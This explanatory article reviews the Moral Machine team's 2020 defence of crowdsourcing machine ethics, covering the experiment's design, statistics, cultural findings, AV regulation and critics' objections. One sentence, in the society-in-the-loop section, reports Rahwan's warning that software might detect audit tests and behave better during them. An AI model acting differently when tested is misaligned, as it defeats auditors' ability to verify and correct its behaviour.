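# "Crowdsourcing Moral Machines" (2020): the Moral Machine team's case for asking the public about machine ethics

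## The article and the experiment it looks back on

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A team centred on the MIT Media Lab launched it in June 2016 and collected about 40 million of these choices from around the world. In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) look back on the project and defend it against its critics. The eight-page article appeared in the March 2020 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists.

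The five authors had run the experiment themselves. Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics, the psychologist Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan of MIT planned the research; Edmond Awad and Sohan Dsouza built the site. By 2020 Shariff was at the University of British Columbia, Awad was teaching economics at the University of Exeter, and Rahwan also directed a centre at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin. The five had already published the results in *Nature*, with three other co-authors, as *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). Most of the 2020 article is a defence of the experiment. It opens with replies to seven objections, then describes the platform and a few of its findings, and closes with a proposal for how public opinion should reach regulators.

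Awad and colleagues want computer scientists to pay more attention to the ethics of automated vehicles (AVs), their term for self-driving cars. They begin with a complaint their readers would recognise, that people keep asking engineers and roboticists how they would solve an old philosophical puzzle, even when their work has nothing to do with it. Many of these engineers and roboticists were never trained to answer such questions.

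The Trolley Problem goes back to a 1967 paper by the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the usual version, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people on the track ahead. A man standing by a switch must decide whether to divert it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead. Philosophers used the case and its many variants to test moral principles against intuition. Psychologists and neuroscientists later used it to study how people actually make such judgments.

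In the version for cars, which the team calls the AV-Trolley, an AV with failed brakes is about to run over five pedestrians and can avoid them only by swerving into a barrier, which would kill its sole passenger. The scenario can be varied, for example by putting three passengers in the car, two of them children. Unlike the man at the switch, who acts once and on the spot, whoever programs the car decides in advance for every car that runs the program, and has time to ask other people what they think.

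### How a session worked

Visitors who chose the site's "Judge" mode, the source of the data, saw two pictures under the question "What should the self-driving car do?" In both pictures the AV's brakes had suddenly failed. In one it stayed on course and killed one group; in the other it swerved and killed a different group. The visitor clicked on the outcome they judged better. A session had thirteen scenes, and people could play as many sessions as they liked or leave partway through.

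Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of twenty: a man, a woman, a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a boy, a girl, an elderly man and woman, a large man and woman, a male and female athlete, a male and female executive, a male and female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Twelve of the thirteen scenes tested age, gender, fitness, social status, number and species, with two scenes for each dimension. The thirteenth was fully random, with any mix of characters on either side.

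The software built each of the twelve test scenes to isolate one contrast. For age, it put equal numbers on both sides and matched each younger character with an older one of the same sex, so that two girls might face two elderly women. For number, it started with two identical groups and added characters to one. For social status, it classed homeless people and criminals as low, and executives, doctors and pregnant women as high. Awad and colleagues dropped the criminals, doctors and pregnant women from the published status result, and they note in the supplement to the *Nature* paper that they do not endorse valuing some people above others.

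Three more dimensions varied at random alongside these six:

- which group would die if the car simply stayed on course;
- whether one of the groups was riding in the car or both were crossing the road;
- whether the pedestrians were crossing on a green signal, on a red one, or where there was no signal.

These multiply every basic scene by eighteen, which gives about 26 million possible scenes, not counting the fully random ones. Of the basic scenes, 1,168,629 are about number and only 461 are about age, though every full session covered both dimensions equally.

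In one scene from the *Nature* paper, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. A visitor who keeps the car on course may be protecting the boy, penalising the jaywalkers, siding with passengers or preferring not to swerve, and one click isn't enough to tell which. The experiment varied the attributes of the scenes independently across millions of clicks so that the effect of each could be separated from the rest.

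The Moral Machine did not let visitors choose to slow the car down. In *Inside the Moral Machine*, Awad and Dsouza recall confused visitors asking why the car could not just stop "and avoid all this mess". The designers left that option out on purpose, because people would have taken an escape that satisfied everyone and the team would have learned nothing about the hard choice. Awad and colleagues accept that safe driving and appropriate speed matter greatly to the wider debate about AVs. They defend the restriction only for this experiment, and critics have since disputed whether it distorts the answers.

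### Who answered

The site launched on 23 June 2016 as a companion survey to a paper on AVs that Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan published in *Science* the same day. It crashed within half an hour. Awad and Dsouza had modelled it on personality quizzes and designed it for sharing. At the end of a session, visitors learned which character they had spared most and how their priorities compared with everyone else's. In October it reached the front page of Reddit twice. News coverage and YouTube performers who filmed themselves agonising over the scenes brought further waves of visitors. The team also added nine languages to the original English. After 18 months the site had collected 40 million decisions (39.61 million, in the *Nature* paper's count) from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

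No conventional survey could have managed this, but the visitors selected themselves. Most were men (70%, according to Awad and colleagues), most had been to college, and most were in their twenties or thirties. The researchers argue that the sample resembles the internet-connected, technically minded people most likely to buy an AV early. That defence is reasonable but limited, because pedestrians have as much at stake in these choices as buyers do. When the researchers re-weighted the American answers to match census figures for age, gender, income and education, the five largest effects kept their order and hardly changed in size.

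That is reassuring about the variables they could adjust for. But the adjustment assumes, as they acknowledge, that a 60-year-old woman who played the game thinks like one who never heard of it, and they made it for only one country. In the *Nature* paper, they advised policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

The site is still online, but data collection appears to have ended. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project* page links to the site and describes the survey in the past tense. The published total has also stayed at 40 million, which the team had reached after 18 months. The 2020 article gives that figure, and so does *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026), which uses the country results as a benchmark for language models.

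### Reading the numbers

The team used conjoint analysis to infer preferences from visitors' clicks. In this survey method, people choose between bundles of attributes, and the analyst works out how much each attribute affected their choices. The result for each attribute is its average marginal component effect (AMCE). This is the share of groups with the attribute that visitors spared, minus the share of groups with the opposite attribute that they spared, averaged over everything else that varied in the scene.

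For pedestrians crossing legally, as against illegally, the AMCE is 0.35. That does not mean that visitors spared them 35% of the time. The team calculated this effect only from scenes in which a lawful group faced an unlawful one, so in every scene one of the two survived. The two shares therefore add up to 1 and differ by 0.35:

*p* + *q* = 1 and *p* − *q* = 0.35, so *p* = 0.675 and *q* = 0.325.

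Visitors spared the lawful group 67.5% of the time and the unlawful group 32.5%. An AMCE of 0 would mean an even split, and 1 would mean visitors always spared the lawful group.

The *Nature* paper shows most of its nine effects as bars on a chart. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists them as numbers, and the same arithmetic converts each one into a split.

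| Visitors tended to spare | AMCE | Implied split |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79% to 21% |
| More characters over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5% to 24.5% |
| Younger over older | 0.49 | 74.5% to 25.5% |
| Lawful pedestrians over unlawful | 0.35 | 67.5% to 32.5% |
| Higher status over lower | 0.35 | 67.5% to 32.5% |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58% to 42% |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56% to 44% |
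| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55% to 45% |
| Those the car spares by staying on course | 0.06 | 53% to 47% |

These are shares of decisions, though they are easy to misread as shares of people. If 35% of visitors always spared lawful pedestrians and the other 65% ignored the signal, splitting evenly, the AMCE would be 0.35. It could also be 0.35 if every visitor leaned mildly towards sparing the lawful. A regulator might care a good deal about which of these was true, but the average is the same in both cases.

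The ranking also depends on how the team built the scenes. In the data behind the main results, every test scene for age had younger people on one side and older people on the other, and every test scene for gender had men on one side and women on the other. The team later added a few scenes with similar groups on both sides but kept them out of the main analysis. Awad and colleagues expect that giving such scenes equal weight would halve the effects for age, gender, fitness, status and species, raise those for lawfulness, passengers and staying on course, and leave the effect for number unchanged. They thought this would make the comparison between the nine effects unfair, and there is a case for that view, since a scene with children on both sides can't be used to measure a preference about age. Still, the directions of the preferences are more certain than their order, because halving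 the age effect of 0.49 would bring it to about 0.25, well below the figure for lawful crossing.

### What the team found

The 2020 article covers only a few results, starting with the three largest effects: visitors preferred to spare humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. In the *Nature* paper, Awad and colleagues had called these possible "building blocks" for machine ethics, or at least topics that policymakers should consider. The third preference conflicts with Germany's official guidelines for automated driving, which forbid any distinction by age. Nearly half a million people also filled in an optional survey, and when the team split them by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion, no group reversed any of the nine preferences.

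Countries did differ, though mostly in degree. The team computed the nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents (the smallest had 101, the largest 448,125), then used an algorithm to group countries with similar profiles. This produced three large clusters. The Western cluster covers North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan and Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and other places with French influence.

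The preference for the young is much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster. Southern visitors also favoured women and fit people more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly. A low country score can be mistaken for no preference, because the project's results site rescales each effect so that the lowest country gets 0 and the highest gets 1. Ng and Kasneci report scores of 0.68 for the United States and 0.00 for Japan on sparing the greater number. Japanese visitors still spared the larger group more often than not, but by the smallest margin of the 117 countries ranked.

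To check how far its map could be trusted, the team divided the data into nine clusters and compared them with nine cultural groups from an established map of world values. About 59% of countries fell in a cluster where their own cultural group was the largest, far more than under random assignment, so the pattern is not due to chance. But about four in ten fell in clusters where another group was the largest, so "Western", "Eastern" and "Southern" are best treated as loose labels.

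The last finding is that visitors from countries with a stronger rule of law, as measured by the World Bank's governance indicator, had a stronger preference for sparing pedestrians who cross legally over jaywalkers. Awad and colleagues suggest that people in countries with weaker institutions judge offenders more leniently because they are used to seeing rules broken and seldom punished. This pattern does not follow the three clusters, since the preference is about equally strong in each.

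The effect is modest. Across 122 countries the rank correlation is 0.30, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law is associated with an increase of 3.4 percentage points in the preference. Differences in who took part could account for some of this. Awad and colleagues observe that high-status people are over-represented among visitors to the website, especially in countries with high income inequality, so the samples may represent some countries' populations less well than others.

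## The team's case: public opinion should inform regulators, not replace them

Awad and colleagues do not want regulators to count the clicks as votes, the use that would make the sample's make-up matter most. The first objection they answer is that it is irresponsible even to ask citizens about AV ethics, because they are too naïve. The subject is complicated, and although a thought experiment makes it easy to poll people about it, those who answer may be biased or ill-informed.

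The team concedes that policy experts, not a referendum, should settle the ethical trade-offs. But it argues that experts serve the public better when they know what citizens want. Experts can accommodate the public's preferences, or use them to break a tie when they cannot agree among themselves. If they find the preferences objectionable and overrule them, they can anticipate resistance and work out how to justify their decision publicly.

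Foreseeing resistance is useful even if the critic is right about the public. A minister who thinks a popular view is prejudice still needs to know how popular it is, because she will have to defend her rule against it. Accommodating a popular view, or using it to break a tie, needs a further argument, because popularity does not make a view good.

The team made the same case to a wider audience in *Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, an article in *Behavioral Scientist*. They call the role of crowdsourcing "modest yet valuable" and compare it with two tools that American policymakers already have. Opinion polls are expensive, reach only people willing to answer, and often leave the reasons for an opinion unclear. Federal agencies also invite public comments on proposed regulations, but few people outside the affected industries hear about them, and the drafts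 can be too technical for most citizens. A website that people enjoy using reaches far more citizens, though still only those willing to answer. Randomly varying the scenes can also show which features changed people's answers.

The team acknowledges three limits in the essay. They say nobody should turn the results directly into policy or hand them to engineers as code. The site's visitors do not represent the general population, and the scenarios leave out much that matters on real roads, including any uncertainty about what will happen. The team asks only that the judgments "qualitatively inform" policymakers.

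In a footnote to the 2020 article, they add that the experiment restricted the answers people could give, so the responses alone are not enough to guide the programming of AVs. They cite work by Leon Sütfeld and colleagues suggesting that the results hold up when researchers present the scenes in other ways, but they want more tests of whether the findings apply outside the experiment.

### Society in the loop

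The wider scheme comes from Rahwan's *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017). He starts from an older engineering idea, the human in the loop, in which a person supervises an automated system, corrects it when it goes wrong and answers for the harm it does. This works well when everyone wants the same thing from the machine, as with an autopilot that has to land a plane safely. It works less well for software that steers millions of cars, because the people affected have conflicting interests and a supervisor has no obvious authority to choose between those interests.

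Rahwan defines society in the loop as human in the loop plus a social contract. The idea of a social contract comes from Thomas Hobbes and later philosophers, who held that a government's power is legitimate because the governed consent to it. For algorithms, Rahwan thinks a society must agree on how to trade one value against another, such as security against privacy, and on who benefits and who bears the burdens. If driverless cars make roads safer, for instance, people have to decide how to divide the gain in safety between passengers and pedestrians.

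Regulators already make such trade-offs. A speed limit of zero would end road deaths but also end driving, so regulators look for a balance that people will tolerate and adjust it as they learn. The trade-off is harder to see in an AV, where it may depend on many small design choices and shift as the software learns from experience.

Someone must also check that the machines comply with the agreement. Reading a learning system's source code reveals little about how it will behave, so Rahwan suggests that auditors test the behaviour itself, for example by running a car's software through simulated traffic to see whether it protects passengers at the expense of cyclists. He warns that software might detect the test and behave better during it, as some cars' emissions controls have done, so he wants monitoring to continue on real roads. The process is more like public feedback on legislation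 than an operator directly controlling a machine. Awad and colleagues expect it to take many rounds and say it may be "painfully slow".

In the 2020 article, they divide the work among four groups:

- Engineers build and refine the machines, and explain what they can do.
- Philosophers, lawyers and social theorists propose how the machines ought to behave, and look for hidden moral hazards.
- Behavioural scientists measure how far the public trusts the machines and what it expects of them.
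- Regulators monitor how the machines perform, share the data with engineers and citizens, and use their powers to change the incentives of the companies.

The Moral Machine is a tool for behavioural scientists. It supplies data on social norms in the team's diagram of the system, which they say does not depict any actual regulator. Norms are one of four influences in the diagram, alongside law, the market and the physical layout of roads and cities. The team also sees social scientists as go-betweens, because ethicists are seldom trained to give advice in a form that engineers can program, and engineers can't always describe their systems in terms that ethicists and lawyers use.

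Rahwan's earlier paper includes a stage that this division of labour lacks, which is negotiation between collecting people's values and checking the machines. One method he suggests is the philosopher Derek Leben's proposal to program cars with the choices that rational people would make if they did not know whether they would be passengers or pedestrians. In the 2020 version, behavioural scientists may report that the public favours the young and philosophers may object, but none of the four groups has the task of settling the dispute. Presumably it falls to the regulators.

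### Foreseeing resistance

The team's main example is Germany, whose transport minister appointed an ethics commission in July 2016, a month after the Moral Machine went online. Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, chaired the commission, and its fourteen members included law professors, philosophers, executives from Daimler and Volkswagen, a Catholic bishop, and the heads of the national automobile club and consumer federation. According to the commission's report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), they held five plenary meetings, questioned outside experts at a sixth, and test-drove experimental cars. Its account of the procedure mentions no public survey. One of the commission's twenty rules entitles citizens to information about the new technology, but none gives them a say in how cars should behave in a crash.

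The commission agrees with the public about animals, and would have cars accept harm to animals or property if this prevents injury to people. But the public favoured the young, while the commission strictly prohibited any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. Awad and colleagues mention only age, but the same rule also excludes the visitors' milder preferences for women and for fit people. A German minister who learned of these results would have no duty to change the rule, but she would know which part of it most needed explaining.

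The team extends the point to other countries, with less success. Suppose AVs gave pedestrians who obey the signal more protection and jaywalkers less. Awad and colleagues expect high acceptance of such a rule in the Netherlands and Singapore, but think it "may stir anger" in the United States, Sweden and Britain. They chose these five countries because the consultancy KPMG had ranked them the most ready for AVs, and the five fall on both sides of the world average for sparing lawful pedestrians.

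Visitors from every country in the team's ranking leaned towards sparing the lawful, even in the three below-average countries where the team foresees anger. The scale on the team's chart runs from 0.25 to 0.45. Converted like the worldwide figures, a score of 0.30 means that visitors spared the lawful group 65% of the time, and a score of 0.40 means 70%. A gap of that size is a poor basis for predicting acceptance in one country and anger in another.

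Anger would depend on how strongly the dissenters felt, which the experiment did not measure. The link between this preference and the rule of law does not explain the split either, because all five countries have strong legal institutions. Britons might well resent the rule, since crossing against a red signal is generally not an offence in Britain, but that is a guess based on British law, not the data. The team gives sounder advice in its Behavioral Scientist essay, where it says governments should survey representative samples of their own citizens before borrowing another country's guidelines.

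### Breaking ties

The essay also gives the German rule that bans distinctions by age as an example of a tie between experts. The rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, yet allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. The team reads this as an attempt to fit two contradictory expert opinions into one recommendation, and suggests that policymakers could let the public's preferences decide between them.

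The Ethics Commission had partly reconciled the two. Its members wrote only that such programming "may be justifiable" if it lowers the risk to every road user equally. It is then in everyone's interest beforehand, because nobody yet knows who the victims will be. They compared it to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom no one can identify in advance. But they rejected sacrificing one person to save several others in an actual emergency.

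The commission's members did disagree about a narrower case, in which several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many of them to save. The commission reported no consensus on this case and recommended further study. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, likewise concludes that the members could not agree on a consistent explanation of their rule.

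Letting the public break this tie would be a significant step. Visitors to the Moral Machine strongly favoured the larger group, so a commission that deferred to them would have told manufacturers to save the greater number. The question also touches on German constitutional law. In 2006, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled on a law that would have let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, and held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save other potential victims. The team's proposal limits the public's role to questions on which experts are divided, but experts tend to divide over the hardest questions, and there the public's preference would decide the outcome.

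Another remark in the 2020 article makes the proposal look even less modest. In answering a different objection, Awad and colleagues say that a main objective of crowdsourcing is to find "the best possible alignment between regulations and citizen preferences", largely so that people will trust and accept AVs. This can be consistent with their reply about naïve citizens if "best possible" means as close as sound ethics allows. But a regulator who wants alignment starts from the public's answer and needs a reason to depart from it, while one who only wants to be well informed starts from the experts' answer and treats public opinion as one more fact. Both might well end up with the German ban on using age, but they might disagree about saving the greater number.

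Rahwan argues for listening to the public because it helps form moral values, which is a better reason than trust in the product. In his view, experts can influence these values by supplying facts but cannot dictate them, and the values must shape the standards by which people judge both experts and algorithms. He is responding to the journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that ordinary people cannot master every policy question and that public opinion should serve only as a check on those in power. Rahwan sees much merit in this argument but thinks Lippmann overlooked the public's part in forming moral values.

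Under this argument, the public does more than break ties, and the argument would hold even if public opinion had no effect on whether people buy AVs. It offers less support for the Moral Machine in particular, because Rahwan is describing values that develop over years of social life, and thirteen quick choices on a website are at best a rough measure of them.

### What regulators did

In March 2020, Awad and colleagues wrote that Germany was still the only country with any guidelines for AVs. That was too sweeping, since Nevada had passed a law allowing self-driving cars in 2011, as Kirchmair notes. Luetge (2017), a member of the German commission, was more careful in *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving*, claiming that few countries, if any, had drawn up a broad ethics code before regulating.

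In September 2020, a group of fourteen experts advising the European Commission published *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). Bonnefon, who wrote "Crowdsourcing Moral Machines" with four colleagues, chaired the group. Three of the report's twenty recommendations bear directly on crashes.

Recommendation 1 is that AVs should not cause more physical harm than conventional driving or put any category of road user, such as cyclists or pedestrians, at greater risk. This applies to each new model and software update, so a good average across all AVs is not enough. Recommendation 5 is that AVs should help correct existing inequalities. If cyclists die more often than their share of time on the road would predict, cars might slow down near them or leave them more room, as long as the total harm to other groups does not rise.

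Recommendation 6 covers crashes like those in the Moral Machine. The group treats such a crash as "a limit case of risk management". It is hard to tell when ordinary caution becomes a choice between victims, and the group did not try to say who should be spared. By default, it would accept what a car does in such a crash if the car had followed the principles of risk and ethics throughout and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

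This leaves very little role for the Moral Machine's rankings. Under the European approach, a car might give young children extra room because their movements are hard to predict, not because their lives count for more. The group also names elderly people among the most vulnerable road users, so they could benefit from the same policy.

Bonnefon and colleagues based their recommendations on the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights. They sought comment from a limited range of outsiders. In *The European Commission report on ethics of connected and automated vehicles*, Santoni de Sio (2021), the group's rapporteur, recalls a workshop where researchers, policymakers, associations and industry experts could propose changes to a draft.

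The group wanted to involve the wider public later, through "inclusive deliberation" about whether extra protection for some road users was acceptable and what the group's approach to dilemmas would imply. Deliberation answers the worry about naïve citizens better than a larger website would, because participants can hear evidence and one another's arguments before they judge. But the experts had already chosen the principles, and they also asked officials and manufacturers to "reassure" the public about Recommendation 6.

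Germany turned part of its ethics code into law in July 2021. The government's bill, published by the Bundestag as *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), requires driverless vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics. According to the Library of Congress's *Germany* (2021), the explanatory memorandum presents these requirements as taking account of the ethics commission's findings. Lawmakers therefore followed the experts on age, rather than the preference the Moral Machine had recorded.

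The provision does not expressly say whether a car may save the greater number. Lawmakers thus left open the question that had divided the experts, an option the team's account of tie-breaking omits. Kirchmair criticises the act for this reluctance to regulate dilemmas fully. He leans towards minimising harm, possibly even if that means offsetting lives against each other, but he bases this mainly on the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights. He thinks surveys such as the Moral Machine are not enough to decide the matter, but that it would be a mistake to ignore them if they validly show a clear tendency.

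Britain has done the most to consult the public, but on a different question. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to issue a statement of safety principles, under which AVs must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government published a draft in June 2026 and opened *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that anyone could answer without technical expertise. According to *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, by the law firm CMS, the draft contains ten principles, which cover vehicle control, hazards, traffic rules, other road users and road conditions. The insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

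Alongside the draft, the government released *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, a study in which members of the public deliberated about how safe AVs should be. This is close to what the team had asked for, because officials gathered citizens' views but left the decision to experts and ministers. However, Parliament had already set the overall standard, so the public's views could affect only how the government explains it in detail. None of the draft's five themes concerns choosing between victims.

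## Objections to the crash dilemmas, and the team's replies

The lack of rules about choosing between victims would not surprise most AV engineers. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, reviews engineers' writing on the Trolley Problem and finds that they widely reject it as a guide to design. They want a car that avoids collisions, and they regard a crash in which the car can pick its victims as implausible or extremely rare. Awad and colleagues answer six objections besides the worry about naïve citizens, and several reflect this engineering view.

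### Simple scenes

In a real emergency, an AV will have more options than staying on course or swerving. It also can't predict exactly what each option will lead to, because its sensor readings contain noise and the harm depends on things like the road surface, the speed of other vehicles and the health of the people it hits. Visitors to the Moral Machine had only two options and knew for certain who would die. The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, whom Krügel cites, argue that judgments about risk differ in kind from judgments about certain outcomes.

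Krügel and Uhl (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a journal article with the same title as the thesis, give an example of a preference that dilemmas with certain outcomes can't reveal. Suppose a car must either expose one person to a one-in-two risk of death or expose two people to a one-in-three risk that both die. The first option causes 0.5 deaths on average and the second about 0.67, so anyone who wants the fewest expected deaths will choose the first. Anyone who wants the best chance that nobody dies will choose the second. In a Moral Machine scene one group always dies, so researchers can't tell from the clicks how many people care most about the chance that nobody dies.

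The team replies that the scenes are simple on purpose. To learn whether age matters, an experimenter has to change the ages and hold everything else constant. A realistic crash would mix age with speed, weather and angle of impact, and the answers would apply to few other crashes. In the book chapter *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan add that a simple dilemma lets ordinary people see a trade-off that would otherwise stay hidden in software, where only engineers could object to it.

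The software architect Brendan Dixon rejects this defence in Mind Matters' *The “Moral Machine” Is Bad News for AI Ethics*. He writes that the difficulty of the real problem does not make a fictional one a useful substitute. He slightly misstates the team's reason, which is experimental control, but control within an experiment does not guarantee that the results hold outside it. Testing whether they do requires restoring the features the dilemmas leave out and checking whether people's answers change.

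Krügel and Matthias Uhl did this for risk, in three online studies with 1,011 Americans that Krügel describes in his thesis. In the classic trolley case, 92% would divert the trolley to kill one person and save five. When the five had a 1% chance of jumping clear, 91% would still divert it. The share fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, reaching 49% at 80%. At that point, an average of one person would die on either track (5 × 0.2 = 1 on the main track), so an even split makes sense. Some participants chose not to divert the trolley even at lower chances of escape, perhaps because they valued the possibility that nobody would die. The answers were almost the same when an empty AV had to pass close to either five road workers or one, with accident risks of 1% or less.

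This is good evidence for the team, because judgments did not change abruptly when outcomes became uncertain. But they did change, so percentages from scenes where death is certain will not apply exactly to scenes where it is only a risk. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) reports a similar result from four experiments. Most participants programmed their AV to save five pedestrians over its driver, but the perceived risk of injury affected their choice. Neither set of experiments shows whether the preference for saving the young would persist equally well under uncertainty.

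### Rare crashes and public trust

An AV faces a trolley problem only if it approaches a crossing too fast, its brakes fail, it has no other way to stop, and the pedestrians stand still. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, as summarised by Krügel, thinks these conditions conflict, because a car with enough control to choose its victims probably has enough control to avoid the crash. Rebecca Davnall goes further and argues from the physics of driving that emergency braking is always the best response, which would mean that an AV never needs to rank victims.

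The team's first reply is about trust. Even one crash of this kind could shock the public, and engineers are supposed to plan for rare cases with severe consequences. As Bonnefon and colleagues point out in their chapter, the first death involving a car in self-driving mode, in 2016, drew more media attention than the roughly 15,000 crashes human drivers had in the United States that day.

Later events support only part of this. In August 2023, Cruise and Waymo won full approval to run paid driverless taxis throughout San Francisco. Two months later, a Cruise car ran over a pedestrian and dragged her several metres, and the authorities revoked the company's licence. This shows that a single crash can do enormous damage, but the scandal was about a car that drove on to the side of the road with a woman caught underneath, not about a choice between victims. If any shocking crash can destroy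 trust, the AV-Trolley deserves attention only in proportion to its share of such crashes, and the team gives no reason to think that share is large.

### The statistical trolley problem

The second reply is much stronger because it does not depend on brakes failing. When an AV is in a middle lane between a truck and a cyclist, moving away from the truck protects its passengers but puts the cyclist at slightly more risk. On almost every trip nobody is hurt, but over millions of miles, how the software positions the car affects who dies.

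Carmakers have thought about how cars should weigh risks. Krügel and Uhl cite Google patents for a system that scores each manoeuvre by multiplying the size of every possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. Another Google patent describes a car that moves away from a truck even if this brings it closer to a small car.

Awad and colleagues illustrate the problem with invented figures.

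| | Passengers killed | Cyclists killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional cars | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Program A | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Program B | 1 | 19 | 20 |

Both programs save 80 lives, so minimising total deaths doesn't settle the choice between them. Both also reduce deaths in each group, so a rule that no group may be worse off than it is today, such as the one the European experts recommended, would allow either. The team asks whether 15 passengers should die for five cyclists or one passenger for 19 cyclists. Put more simply, switching from A to B saves 14 passengers and kills 14 more cyclists.

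Choosing between the programs requires some principle of fairness. If each group's deaths fell by the same proportion, 16 passengers and four cyclists would die, which is close to Program A. A company that sells cars to passengers might prefer B. The example also omits how many people cycle and how far. A regulator would want to know this, because 19 deaths among a few thousand cyclists would mean a far higher risk than 19 among a million.

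The Moral Machine's results are little help here. Visitors strongly favoured saving more people, but the totals are equal, and their preferences about age and species don't apply. The closest result is their slight preference for pedestrians over passengers, 55% to 45%, though the site had no cyclists. That result leans towards A, but it doesn't show how far a car should favour people outside it. If a car should always favour them, one that killed 20 passengers and no cyclists would be better than A. The team concedes that its data do not solve the statistical problem and calls them only a "useful starting point" for experiments.

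Krügel and Uhl have since run such an experiment with 1,807 people in Germany. Each participant saw an AV travelling between two other road users and could drag it to any of 99 positions. A collision was least likely in the middle position, and any collision would kill everyone involved. When each neighbouring car held one person, participants left the AV almost exactly in the middle. When one car held more people, they moved the AV away from it and accepted a higher overall chance of a crash. The shift was small, about nine positions by the researchers' estimate when the split went from one person in each car to five in one and one in the other.

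Participants chose much the same positions when they imagined themselves inside the AV. This is surprising, because Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan found in their 2016 *Science* paper that people approve of cars that would sacrifice passengers for the greater good but would rather not buy them. In a follow-up, 92% of participants correctly said that the middle was the safest place for the AV, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result. People may be more generous when they have to accept a small risk than when they have to give up their lives. They may also be more generous when the risk is imaginary, which is why the researchers suggest repeating the experiment with money at stake.

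In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving* (2025), Krügel and Uhl extended the work to almost 11,000 people in eight countries. Most people in every country weighed the severity of a crash against its probability, and the countries hardly differed. Cyclists received no more protection than their greater vulnerability would justify. The agreement between countries is awkward for the 2020 article, which warns that one set of rules would meet more resistance in some countries than in others. The Moral Machine covered far more countries and many more attributes, so both results can be true. But the crash dilemmas may exaggerate how much countries disagree about the everyday division of risk, which matters far more to regulators.

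The trade-off may also be less harsh than the team's example implies. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) uses a computer simulation to compare an AV that accounts for only its own risk with one that accounts for everyone's. The second car's risk score was 7% to 9% higher than the first's, while other road users' scores were 8% to 22% lower. A regulator could ask for such improvements before deciding whose safety matters more.

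Bonnefon and colleagues also cite the precedent of bull bars, the metal guards on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other cars. They see bull bars as posing the same kind of trade-off, in hardware instead of software. The comparison is good, though those regulators acted without a public survey like the Moral Machine.

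### Armchair judgments

One objection is that people don't always do what they say they would do, so a driving simulator would reveal more about their moral preferences than a website. Awad and colleagues agree that a simulator would be a better guide to behaviour, but they want to know what people believe is right when they have time to think. An AV can act on those beliefs rather than do what people would do in a panic.

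Dixon says in the Mind Matters article that he trusts the quarterback on the field more than the man watching the game. But hardly any driver has practised choosing between victims the way a quarterback repeatedly practises a play, so the team is right that a driver's reflexes are a poor model for a car.

A harder problem is that armchair judgments might depend on how researchers present the scene. *Goodness behind a wheel*, a study of moral judgment in traffic simulations, warns that answers to dilemmas about sacrificing people are especially sensitive to wording. If so, there may be no single considered judgment to program.

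Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019), in *How does the method change what we measure?*, tested this for traffic dilemmas. In their first study, 85 people each chose between single victims in 40 scenes, half shown as a realistic road and half as text. About half the participants wore virtual-reality headsets and had roughly four seconds to decide, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In the second study, all 93 participants wore headsets and had only 1.2 or 1.6 seconds in some scenes. Across all conditions, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%.

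The format made little difference overall. Age mattered less under the shortest time limits, possibly because people misidentified the victims or pressed the wrong button. In the second study, elderly people also fared better in the realistic scenes than in the text versions. The researchers suggest the word "elderly" may have drawn attention to age, or participants may have mistaken the figures on the road for younger adults.

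The team cites this study as support, which is fair for age and gender. But most participants were students, and the comparison between headsets and screens was inconclusive on age. Every scene also required a choice between victims, so the study can't show whether the preference for saving more people depends on that format.

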